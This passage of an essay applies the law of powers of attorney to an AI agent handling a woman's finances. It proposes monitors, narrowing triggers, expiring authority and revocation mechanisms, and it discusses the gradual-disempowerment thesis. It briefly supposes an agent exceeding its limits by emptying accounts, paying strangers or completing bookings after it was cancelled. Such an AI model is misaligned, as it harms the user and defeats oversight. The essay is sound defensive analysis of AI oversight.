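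Checking random entries is a poor substitute for reporting exceptions. A busier household might make 100 payments a month, one of them for an unwanted subscription. A reader who checks five at random has a 5% chance of finding it in any given month and about a 46% chance over a year. A rule that flags every new payee would flag the subscription at its first payment. Random checks are more useful for testing the rules, since they might turn up a kind of payment that no rule covers.

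Ana could also get too many exception reports, and then she would ignore them as she ignores other notifications. She should be able to raise the thresholds for harmless matters, such as a grocery bill that varies from week to week. The provider should not be able to raise them for her, and no setting should hide a payment that the provider profits from.

The monthly account must also carry its notes forward each month. If Ana was on vacation and missed the June account, Fernhill would charge her again in July, and a simple program would now class the charge as a regular bill at the usual amount. The July entry should still read "No approval from Ana", and so should later entries until she approves or cancels the subscription.

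## Keeping oversight when the principal can no longer supervise

Even an accurate monthly account is of little use to a principal who can no longer read it. American judges once dealt with this problem simply, by holding that an agent's authority ended when the principal lost the capacity to manage her affairs.

### Why incapacity used to end an agent's authority

*Incompetent Principals, Competent Third Parties, and the Law of Agency* (Meiklejohn, 1986) explains that agency traditionally rested on the principal's ability to understand what the agent did and to approve or disapprove of it. Boxx adds that the principal also had to be able to end the arrangement at any time. A principal in a coma cannot judge what her agent has done or dismiss him. As early as 1839, a New Hampshire court held that a principal's incapacity revoked the agent's authority.

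Courts did not apply the rule consistently. Lionel Campbell, who was 62 and healthy, gave his son a full power of attorney in 1965. On December 9, 1976, Campbell had a cerebral hemorrhage and became incompetent. The next day his son used Campbell's money to buy a Treasury bond with a face value of $200,000, for about $155,000. The bond paid little interest, but the government accepted such bonds at face value as payment for estate tax, so the purchase made sense mainly if Campbell died soon. He died 23 days later. The government argued that the power of attorney had ended with the hemorrhage, but the Court of Claims upheld the purchase. Meiklejohn estimates that the estate saved about $20,000.

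The son made a clever investment, but his father had no say in it and the heirs got the benefit. Courts were stricter when deciding whether an agent could continue to act. In 1934 a California court upheld an order that kept a son away from his incompetent father's property, although the father, at 87, had authorized him to run the business until the estate's final distribution. Families could not plan around such decisions, because an agent might learn only after acting whether he had the authority to do so.

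### How powers became durable

In 1954 Virginia became the first state to let a power of attorney continue after incapacity if the document provided for it. The model statute of 1964 was more cautious. It required a judge to approve the power, and the principal had to list her income and property in the document and file it with the court. It covered only small estates, and most states that adopted it set limits between $3,000 and $60,000. If the property grew past the limit, the power ended. Under a $60,000 limit, a widow whose savings rose from $59,000 to $61,000 would have lost her agent, perhaps when she was already too ill to appoint another.

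Later model statutes dropped these restrictions. *Durable Powers as an Alternative to Guardianship* (Whitton, 2007) reports that the Uniform Probate Code first included durable powers in 1969 to offer an inexpensive form of surrogate decision-making. By 1983 all fifty states had laws allowing them.

Under earlier law, a power of attorney survived the principal's incapacity only if the document said so. Section 104 of the Uniform Power of Attorney Act reverses this default, so the power survives unless the document expressly provides otherwise. NCCUSL assumed that most people would want this as protection against guardianship. That seems right, but a principal who never thinks about the question now gives her agent authority that continues even if she can no longer check on him.

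### Waiting until the power is needed

Under section 109, a power takes effect when the principal signs it unless she chooses a later date or event. For a springing power, she can name someone to decide whether the event has happened, including the agent himself. Suppose Ana appoints her brother as her agent and lets him decide when she has become incapacitated. He could declare her incapacitated in writing and start using her accounts the next day.

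If Ana names nobody, or the person she named can't or won't decide, the Act lets a doctor (or, in some states, a psychologist) certify that she is impaired, and lets a lawyer, judge or suitable official certify that she is missing, detained or unable to return to the United States. But nobody can use this rule to challenge the brother's note.

NCCUSL's drafters saw no reason to trust an agent with a power of attorney that takes effect later but not with one that takes effect immediately. Most of the lawyers in their survey said clients preferred immediate powers, though 16% saw no trend. The survey recorded lawyers' impressions of clients who had paid for advice, so it provides little evidence about people who download a form.

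Craft (2015), writing with those people in mind, argues in *Preventing Exploitation and Preserving Autonomy* that springing powers should be the default. An agent cannot misuse a power that has not taken effect, and many principals never become incapacitated. An outsider who must certify incapacity might also notice exploitation. People may be more willing to sign a document that leaves them in control for now, which would spare more of them guardianship.

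However, a springing power protects the principal mostly while she can protect herself, and its protection ends when she loses that ability. With an immediate power, she can watch her agent pay a few bills and dismiss him if he does it badly. Craft's other proposal, a form that asks the principal to choose between a springing and an immediate power, is easier to accept. The Uniform Act's form doesn't offer that choice, so a principal who wants a springing power has to know enough to write the clause herself under "special instructions".

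### Who can watch the agent instead

A principal can appoint two agents, and section 111 lets each act alone by default, but NCCUSL advises against appointing two. While the principal is healthy, she has two people to monitor, and after she loses capacity they may fight for control of her and her money. She can require them to agree on everything, but this slows them down, especially if they live far apart. NCCUSL prefers that she name one agent and a successor to take over if he dies or resigns. Someone can then keep paying her bills, but the successor does not supervise the first agent in the meantime.

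An agent who knows that another agent has breached a duty must report it and, if the principal is incapacitated, must also take reasonable steps to protect her himself. But a brother who never looks at his sister's transactions will rarely know enough for this duty to apply.

A court can also appoint a conservator to manage the principal's property. Under section 108, the agent must then answer to the conservator as well as to the principal. An earlier version of the law let the conservator revoke the power of attorney, but the current Act leaves that decision to the court, out of respect for the principal's choice of agent. This also discourages relatives from seeking guardianship just to remove the agent. The weakness is that the agent answers to himself if the court appoints him conservator. The principal may nominate a conservator in the power of attorney, and NCCUSL observes that people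 typically nominate their agent.

The Act's main substitute for the principal's supervision is a long list of people who may ask a court to review the agent's conduct. Section 116 includes:

- the principal and the agent;
- a guardian, conservator or other fiduciary acting for her, and whoever makes her health-care decisions;
- her spouse, parents, descendants and likely heirs;
- anyone who stands to receive property when she dies, and some beneficiaries of her trusts;
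- a government agency responsible for protecting her welfare;
- her caregiver, or anyone else who can show enough interest in her welfare;
- anyone asked to accept the power of attorney, such as a bank.

Most of these people cannot demand to see the agent's accounts, so they need other evidence to suspect him. A neighbor might notice that the heating is off in January, but not that $300 a week is leaving the principal's account.

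The court must also dismiss the petition for review if the principal asks, unless it finds that she lacks the capacity to revoke the agent's authority. This protects a healthy woman from an interfering son, on the assumption that she can supervise or dismiss the agent herself.

### A healthy principal who cannot keep up

With an AI agent, that assumption may be wrong. Suppose Ana gives her program more to do over the next year. It moves her savings between banks for better rates, disputes charges, renegotiates her insurance and prepares her tax return, carrying out 900 transactions a month. Checking them at a minute each would take her 15 hours. The program can also open an account and empty it while she is asleep. When it claims a tax deduction for her home office, she can read the entry but doesn't know whether she is entitled to it.

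Ana has not lost capacity. Under the Uniform Act, a person is incapacitated only if she can't manage her affairs because she is missing, detained or stranded abroad, or because of an impairment in her ability to handle information or decisions "even with the use of technological assistance". Ana's problem is the amount and difficulty of the work. If the Act applied to her program and her sister asked a court to review it, Ana could have the case dismissed.

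She does resemble an incapacitated principal in one respect, because she can't understand what is done for her well enough to approve or disapprove of it. That inability was the traditional reason for ending an agent's authority. Mistakes may go unnoticed for months, so somebody or something else has to look for them.

Comparing Ana to an incapacitated principal is misleading if it suggests that someone else should make her decisions. She can still explain what she wants and switch the program off, and it would be absurd to appoint a guardian because she has too many transactions. Her difficulty also depends on what the program does. If she limits it to eight payments a month, she can supervise it again, whereas no limit on a human agent will restore the memory of someone with advanced dementia. A relative can often take over from an incapacitated principal because the relative can still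 read the statements, but Ana's sister would find 900 transactions as hard to follow as Ana does.

The Act's reference to technological assistance suggests a better remedy. Ana should first get a clear summary or an independent checking program if either would let her make her own decisions. If neither would, the program is doing too much.

### Giving up control willingly

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that whole societies could end up in a similar position. It predicts that the work AI systems do will become "far too fast, large and complex for humans to oversee". Companies that insist on close human oversight would lose business to those that don't, and governments would face similar pressure from rival states. People could collectively lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state even if every AI system followed its instructions and none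 seized power.

Part of this argument fits Ana well. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to invest less in skills they think machines will soon replace, which makes the machines harder to do without. After three years in which the program chose her insurance, Ana may no longer know what a good policy looks like. She would have lost that judgment through lack of practice, whereas dementia would damage it however much she practiced.

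The argument about competition applies less to Ana, who won't go out of business if she spends an hour checking her program's work. But if landlords in her market accept the first suitable applicant and other people's programs apply within seconds, she may lose each apartment while she is still reading its lease.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes this scenario for treating technology as the main force in history and people as bystanders. The scenario includes feedback that makes the danger worse, such as companies using their wealth to influence politics, but leaves out feedback that could slow or reverse it. For example, people may change their minds about AI, organize against it or come into open conflict over it. Jedlička borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which a new technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

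Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and resist, but they argue that resistance in one area would be undermined from another, for example when companies use their economic power to shape public opinion. Their argument is a reason to expect resistance to be difficult, but not to expect it to fail, and Jedlička is right that a forecast of irreversible decline needs more support. Both papers rely on theory and historical comparison, so neither can show how likely such a decline is.

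The objection is weaker against the narrower claim that someone can lose control through a series of handovers that each seemed sensible. Ana might well resist if she saw how much she had given up. But she agreed to each step separately, and nothing so far makes her consider them together.

### Triggers that narrow the program's authority

A springing power gives an agent more authority when an event occurs. Ana needs the reverse, a set of events that reduce her program's authority.

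| Event | Who decides that it has happened | What the program may do until Ana responds |
|---|---|---|
| The program makes twice its usual number of payments in a week | Her bank | Pay regular bills only |
| Ana has not opened her monthly account for 45 days | The independent reader of her accounts | Pay regular bills only |
| The program starts work on a new subject, such as tax | The independent reader | Prepare documents but not send them |
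| Ana is in the hospital or seems confused | Her sister | Pay regular bills only |

The program should not make any of these decisions. It might fail to detect the event, and its provider might lose commissions if the program reported it. Section 109 lets a human agent certify the event that gives him authority. That is already risky when the agent is the principal's brother, and it would be riskier with software, which can't be sued.

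The triggers narrow the program's authority instead of ending it, so they avoid the main fault of the 1964 property limit. If Ana is in the hospital, the program can still pay her $3,400 of regular bills in the usual amounts to companies it has paid before, so she would keep her apartment. The program could not take on anything new.

Triggers can also give other people too much influence. A controlling sister could keep triggering restrictions by declaring that Ana seemed confused. Ana should therefore be able to lift any restriction herself, just as she could have a petition dismissed under section 116. She should do it in her bank's app, where the program can't argue with her. The sister should need a doctor's opinion that Ana has lost capacity before she can overrule Ana.

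Ana should prepare for that possibility by signing an ordinary durable power of attorney that names her sister and expressly covers the program. The program's own wider authority should not be durable by default. NCCUSL made powers durable so that people could avoid guardianship, and the sister's power would already let Ana avoid it.

### A second program as monitor

Ana could ask a second AI program to watch the first, but she should not make them co-agents. Each could then spend up to her limit, for a total of twice what she allowed, and one might keep moving money into savings while the other kept moving it back.

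She could instead require both agents to approve each payment. This is slow with human agents, but two programs can do it in a second. The protection depends on how different the programs are. Suppose each accepts 5% of fake invoices. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept only one fake invoice in 400. If they use the same language model, they may accept the same fakes, in which case the second program would add almost no protection.

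The simplest arrangement is a monitor that can stop a payment or set off a trigger but can't spend money or change the first program's limits. Its mistakes can delay a payment or let a bad one through, but it can't create a new loss by acting on its own. Late payments can be expensive, so Ana should hear immediately when the monitor stops payment of a regular bill.

### Authority that expires

Under section 110(c) of the Uniform Act, a power of attorney does not expire just because time has passed. Unless the document sets an end date, an agent can still use it 20 years after the principal signed it. This makes sense for a principal who may lose capacity, because she could not renew the power after losing capacity, when she would need it most.

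Ana can renew her program's authority in a minute, so that authority should expire unless she renews it. Suppose she returns to the monthly cap of $3,700 and renews every three months. The program can then spend at most $11,100 between reviews. Her ordinary bills account for $10,200 of this, so if the program pays them correctly, it can waste at most $900. In the worst case, it sends the whole $11,100 to strangers and she still owes the bills.

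Expiry works only with a cap, because a program with full access could empty her accounts long before the first review. The interval is a compromise between limiting her exposure and limiting the number of renewal decisions. Monthly renewal would reduce her exposure between reviews to $3,700 but require twelve decisions a year, while yearly renewal would require one and leave $44,400 exposed.

One objection is that renewal will become routine. Ana will see a familiar screen and tap "Renew" without checking anything. If she does this every time, the $11,100 limit means little, because each tap allows another $11,100 and the yearly total is $44,400 again. Recording her taps as careful reviews would be worse than stating openly that nobody is checking.

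Four requests a year are easier to take seriously than forty a month, but she may still not read the screen, and the design should allow for that. Any permission the program has not used in the past three months should lapse unless she switches it back on, so that tapping through without reading narrows the grant. She should have to enter the spending limit herself instead of accepting last quarter's figure. The screen should list every authority she has added since she started, because it is hard to notice how small extensions add up when she sees them one at a time. Her bank should send the request instead of the provider, which has an interest in her answer. Once a year, her sister or an accountant should go through the payments with her, because that is harder to do without paying attention.

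Renewal is also useful when Ana fails to respond. If she misses the date, the program could keep paying her regular bills for one more month while the bank notifies her sister. Ana may be on vacation, but if she is ill or has begun to lose track of her affairs, the missed renewal could be the first sign anyone gets. Her sister would then have a month to visit her and, if necessary, take over under the durable power of attorney.

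## Revoking authority and making good the loss

If Ana's sister takes over, one of her first decisions will be whether to dismiss the program. She can dismiss it in a moment, but the bank, the shops and any helper programs may go on acting as if it still had authority. The law on human agents has long had to settle who pays for what happens before others learn of a dismissal.

### Ending a human agent's authority

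A principal who has capacity can revoke a power of attorney at any time without giving a reason. A court can also end it, and the agent can resign by telling the principal. If she is incapacitated, section 118 of the Uniform Act requires him to tell someone else too, such as her conservator, a successor agent or her caregiver. Otherwise her bills might go unpaid until someone realized he had quit.

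Section 110 prescribes no form for revocation, which makes it easy to get wrong. If Ana gave her brother a power of attorney in 2024 and signs a new one for her sister in 2026, her brother keeps his authority unless the new document expressly revokes it. NCCUSL explains that a principal may want a second agent just to sign the papers for a distant property, and that appointment shouldn't accidentally cancel the first agent's broader power. Tearing up the original doesn't protect Ana either, because under section 106 a photocopy generally has the same effect as the original.

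Ana should therefore revoke in writing and send the notice to her brother and to every institution that has dealt with him. Under section 119(f), however, a company lacks actual knowledge of a revocation if the employee handling the transaction lacks it. If Ana tells the manager of one branch of a large bank and her brother withdraws $8,000 at another, the bank may still be protected. She should also ask the bank to mark her account so that every clerk sees the notice.

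### Acts done before the news arrives

Suppose Ana mails her brother the revocation on Monday. On Tuesday he pays $1,200 to repair her boiler, and on Wednesday the letter arrives. Under section 110(d), the end of his authority does not affect anyone who acts in good faith without actual knowledge of it, so Tuesday's payment binds Ana. If he reads the letter and withdraws $2,000 for himself on Thursday, he has broken his duty, but a bank that doesn't know about the revocation can still treat the withdrawal as valid. The same rule applies after a principal dies, when her heirs bear the cost.

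Without this rule, an honest agent would have to check that the principal was alive and hadn't changed her mind before paying each bill, and a cautious shop would have to check too.

Apparent authority can outlast actual authority for a similar reason. If Rosa fires Tom, her restaurant manager, without telling the wine merchant, Tom can order another $900 of wine and take it home. The merchant still reasonably believes Tom buys for the restaurant, because Rosa introduced him that way. Rosa owes the $900, which seems fair, since she could have prevented the order by calling the merchant. The rule is harsher on a principal who has lost capacity and can't give such a warning.

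### The bargain with banks

Banks often refuse powers of attorney. In the survey behind the Uniform Act, 63% of respondents reported occasional difficulty in getting a power accepted and another 17% reported frequent difficulty. These figures show that refusal was a common problem for lawyers, but not how many refusals were unjustified or prevented theft.

Section 119 protects anyone who accepts a notarized power of attorney in good faith without actual knowledge that it is invalid or has ended, or that the agent is misusing it. The document only has to appear notarized, so the protection can cover a bank that accepts a forged signature. Under section 120, a bank that refuses without a valid ground faces a court order to accept the power and must pay the other side's reasonable legal costs.

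Suspicion of abuse is a valid ground for refusal, but only if the bank reports it to adult protective services or knows that someone else has. This makes it harder to use "possible abuse" as a routine excuse. It also brings in an agency that can investigate, whereas refusal alone might send a dishonest agent to another bank.

The principal bears the remaining risk. NCCUSL's reason is that a power of attorney is useless as an alternative to guardianship if nobody accepts it. One could add that the principal, not the bank, chose the agent, though this doesn't justify making her bear the loss from a forged power, since she chose nobody. Under the Act, a small number of victims bear losses so that the system works more smoothly for everyone else.

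### What a human agent owes, and what he can pay

Under section 117, an agent who violates the Act must restore the principal's property to the value it would have had without the violation, and repay any of the principal's money spent on the agent's legal fees. Suppose Ana's brother takes $50,000 from her savings, which earn 1% a year, and spends another $10,000 of her money on his defense. After a year he owes $50,500 for the savings and $10,000 for the legal fees, a total of $60,500.

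Restoring value is a poor remedy if he invested the $50,000 in shares now worth $70,000, because he could repay $50,500 and keep $19,500. But the Act leaves other remedies in place. Under the general law of agency, Ana can claim the profits of his disloyalty, so he would have to hand over the whole $70,000.

A power of attorney may include a clause that excuses some of the agent's breaches. NCCUSL thinks such a clause can be useful when a principal expects quarrelsome relatives to sue her agent. Under section 115, the clause cannot excuse dishonest or reckless breaches, and it has no effect if the agent got it into the document by abusing a confidential or fiduciary relationship. If the clause is valid, an agent who carelessly forgets to renew the insurance on the principal's house may owe nothing for the loss if the house burns down.

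Winning in court may not get Ana her money back. If her brother took it to pay gambling debts and owns only a car worth $6,000, she will recover little of the $60,500 she is awarded, and she will have paid a lawyer to win the judgment. A company with large revenues can pay in full, but Ana must first establish that it owes her something, and a term capping damages at $240 may apply however much money the company has.

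### Switching off the program

An AI agent's authority is in one respect easier to revoke than a person's, because a canceled power of attorney still looks valid, while a canceled digital token stops working wherever the recipient checks it. The delegation tokens that South and colleagues propose could include an address where others can check whether a token is still in force. If Ana's bank checks before each payment, her revocation works even if the program never receives notice of it.

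Revoking an agent's access is harder if the user has given it her password, because she must change the password and sign out every open session. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a safer arrangement, in which a digital vault holds the real credentials and gives the agent only a reference to them. According to the paper, canceling the reference is then enough to revoke access, and a thief who copies the reference from the agent gets nothing usable.

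Helper programs are harder to stop. Some tokens let their holder make a copy with narrower permissions for a helper without contacting the company that issued the original. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, calls revocation in these systems "largely unsolved". If Ana cancels the first token, there is no clear mechanism for cancelling every copy. The paper describes standards for broadcasting revocations and for commands such as "Unauthorize", but these work only with services that support them. It also suggests limiting how many times a credential works. If ten helpers were allowed three payments each, Ana would know that at most 30 payments could follow her cancellation.

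Within one system, a single deletion can be enough to revoke authority. In *xChk* (2026), deleting a parent agent also revokes its descendants and their access keys. But suppose Ana and her sister separately authorize the same bookkeeping helper. Deleting the helper because Ana has left would also cut off her sister. *VERA* (2026) instead removes only the authority that depended on the canceled grant, so the helper can continue as long as another valid grant supports it.

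### Orders already on their way

Suppose Ana asks the program to book a $1,400 trip if the fare falls. The program reserves a seat and sends the booking to another company's queue. Ana then cancels the program, its token stops working, and the provider reports that the program has shut down. The next morning, the other company's system completes the queued booking.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, use a similar sequence to show why none of those three signals proves that an agent's authority has ended. MCP and A2A, two common protocols for connecting agents to tools and to each other, treat cancellation as a request for the other side to cooperate. Zhu and Wang's method works in three steps:

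1. The system records the moment of revocation and stops issuing new authority under the old grant.
2. Each company that could still complete an action installs a block, and accounts for everything it accepted before the block.
3. A checker matches these reports, including messages that were in transit between companies, and decides whether the old grant can still cause anything.

The answer can be yes, no or unknown. If a company doesn't reply, the answer is unknown. A shared helper may continue only if it explicitly switches to another person's authority. Otherwise, it could use Ana's sister's authority to finish work that Ana canceled.

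In Zhu and Wang's tests, a scheduled action still went through in two runs that relied on cancellation and in one that recorded the revocation without installing a block. The runs with a block stopped the action, even after a restart. The suite had only 17 cases and involved no outside companies, so it shows how late actions happen but can't show how often they do. A block also can't reverse a booking the airline has already accepted.

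| What Ana wants to stop | Can she stop it at once? | What she may still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| New payments through a bank connection | Yes, if the bank checks the permission each time | Tell the bank that the program has no authority |
| Use of a password she shared | Yes, by changing it and ending open sessions | Check for other logins the program created |
| Helpers with their own tokens | Not reliably | Contact each company or wait for the tokens to expire |
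| An order that a shop has accepted | Often not | Use the shop's cancellation or return policy |
| A completed wire transfer | No | Ask the bank to try to recover it |
| Copies of her emails | No | Ask the provider to delete them |

The program's log may be Ana's best evidence, so she should download it before she asks for any deletion. She should also ask the provider to remove the program's registration with other services. South warns that revoking an agent's access alone may leave it with dormant trust relationships that someone could later exploit.

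### Why the bank should hear first

Suppose Ana cancels the program in its provider's app on June 1, but the program pays a stranger $900 on June 3. She tells her bank on June 5, and the program pays another $900 on June 6. The date she told the bank may determine who bears the loss for each payment.

Under Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers, a consumer who gives someone access to her account is fully liable if that person exceeds his authority, until she notifies the bank that he may no longer make transfers. CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* gives a family member or co-worker as examples, and its definition of "person" includes companies. If the rule covers Ana's provider, the first $900 is probably her loss, while the second counts as unauthorized and she can ask the bank to refund it.

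Lawyers disagree about how clear this is. The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) describes the division of risk between users and banks as largely settled, but a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association says existing protections have an "uncertain application" to payments by AI agents. The second view seems the safer description of the law, since the rule never mentions AI agents. Ana should still act as if the first were right and call her bank before she argues with the provider.

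If Goodwin is right, Ana is worse off than a principal under the Uniform Act. That principal bears the risk of a dishonest agent, but in return banks generally have to accept the agent's authority. Ana would bear a similar risk, but her bank could still refuse to deal with her program.

Other payment methods divide the loss differently. With a credit card, a customer can dispute a charge for goods that she didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed, and Goodwin expects the merchant to bear that loss in practice. A wire transfer can bind her even if nobody authorized it, provided the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith.

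Card networks are adding their own rules. Visa published a framework for AI agents in April 2026 (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026, *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*). According to *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), a guide by Chargeflow, which helps merchants fight payment disputes, Visa's October rules require each instruction to have an expiry date. They also make the cardholder responsible for whatever the agent's provider does, and create no new procedure for disputing it. The expiry date helps Ana if she forgets to cancel, but merchants can cite the responsibility rule against her.

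Goodwin advises providers to apply a revocation before the next transaction executes. This should be a legal duty, because only the provider can see which transactions are queued. The European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act, published in November 2026, would partly address this by letting consumers change at any time how freely an agent may buy for them. Chargeflow notes that the proposal's article on AI agents excludes financial services.

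### Insurance, bonds and provider liability

A provider could buy insurance for its customers, or a bond like the one an English court can require from a deputy. Suppose the provider has a million customers, and each year one in 10,000 loses the full $3,700 in the program's account. The losses come to $370,000 a year, or 37 cents per customer, which a subscription fee could cover.

That calculation assumes the losses are independent. Daniel's dishonesty doesn't make other human agents dishonest, but a faulty update could affect every customer's AI agent on the same night. If it emptied all one million accounts, the loss would be $3.7 billion, and a $10 million bond would pay each customer $10. An insurer therefore has as much reason as Ana to want spending caps and gradual updates, and could refuse to cover a provider that used neither.

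Insurance and bonds also cover different wrongs. Liability insurance often excludes deliberate wrongdoing by the policyholder, so it might cover a misread invoice but not a secret commission. A bond can cover dishonesty, and whoever pays the claim can then seek repayment from the provider. Neither would help Ana much if she had to win a lawsuit first, so the policy or bond should let her claim directly.

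Neither a bond nor insurance should replace the provider's own liability. If an insurer always paid and the premium never changed, the provider would have less reason to fix its program. A sensible law would make the provider refund any payment that exceeded a recorded limit or followed a revocation, and require a bond or insurance in case it couldn't pay. Ana would have to show only the limit or the time she canceled, and the provider could try to recover the money from whichever supplier was at fault.

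One objection is that customers would use refunds to escape purchases they merely regret. Goodwin warns that a buyer who dislikes what the agent chose can claim that it lacked authority, leaving merchants exposed. Automatic refunds for breaches of a recorded limit mostly avoid this problem, but they don't cover many real mistakes. In Goodwin's example, an agent books a flight that meets every stated condition but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags, which a competent human agent would have known to avoid. In such cases, the law could hold the program to the standard of care expected of a competent human agent, and the provider should have to produce its logs so that Ana can argue that the program fell short.
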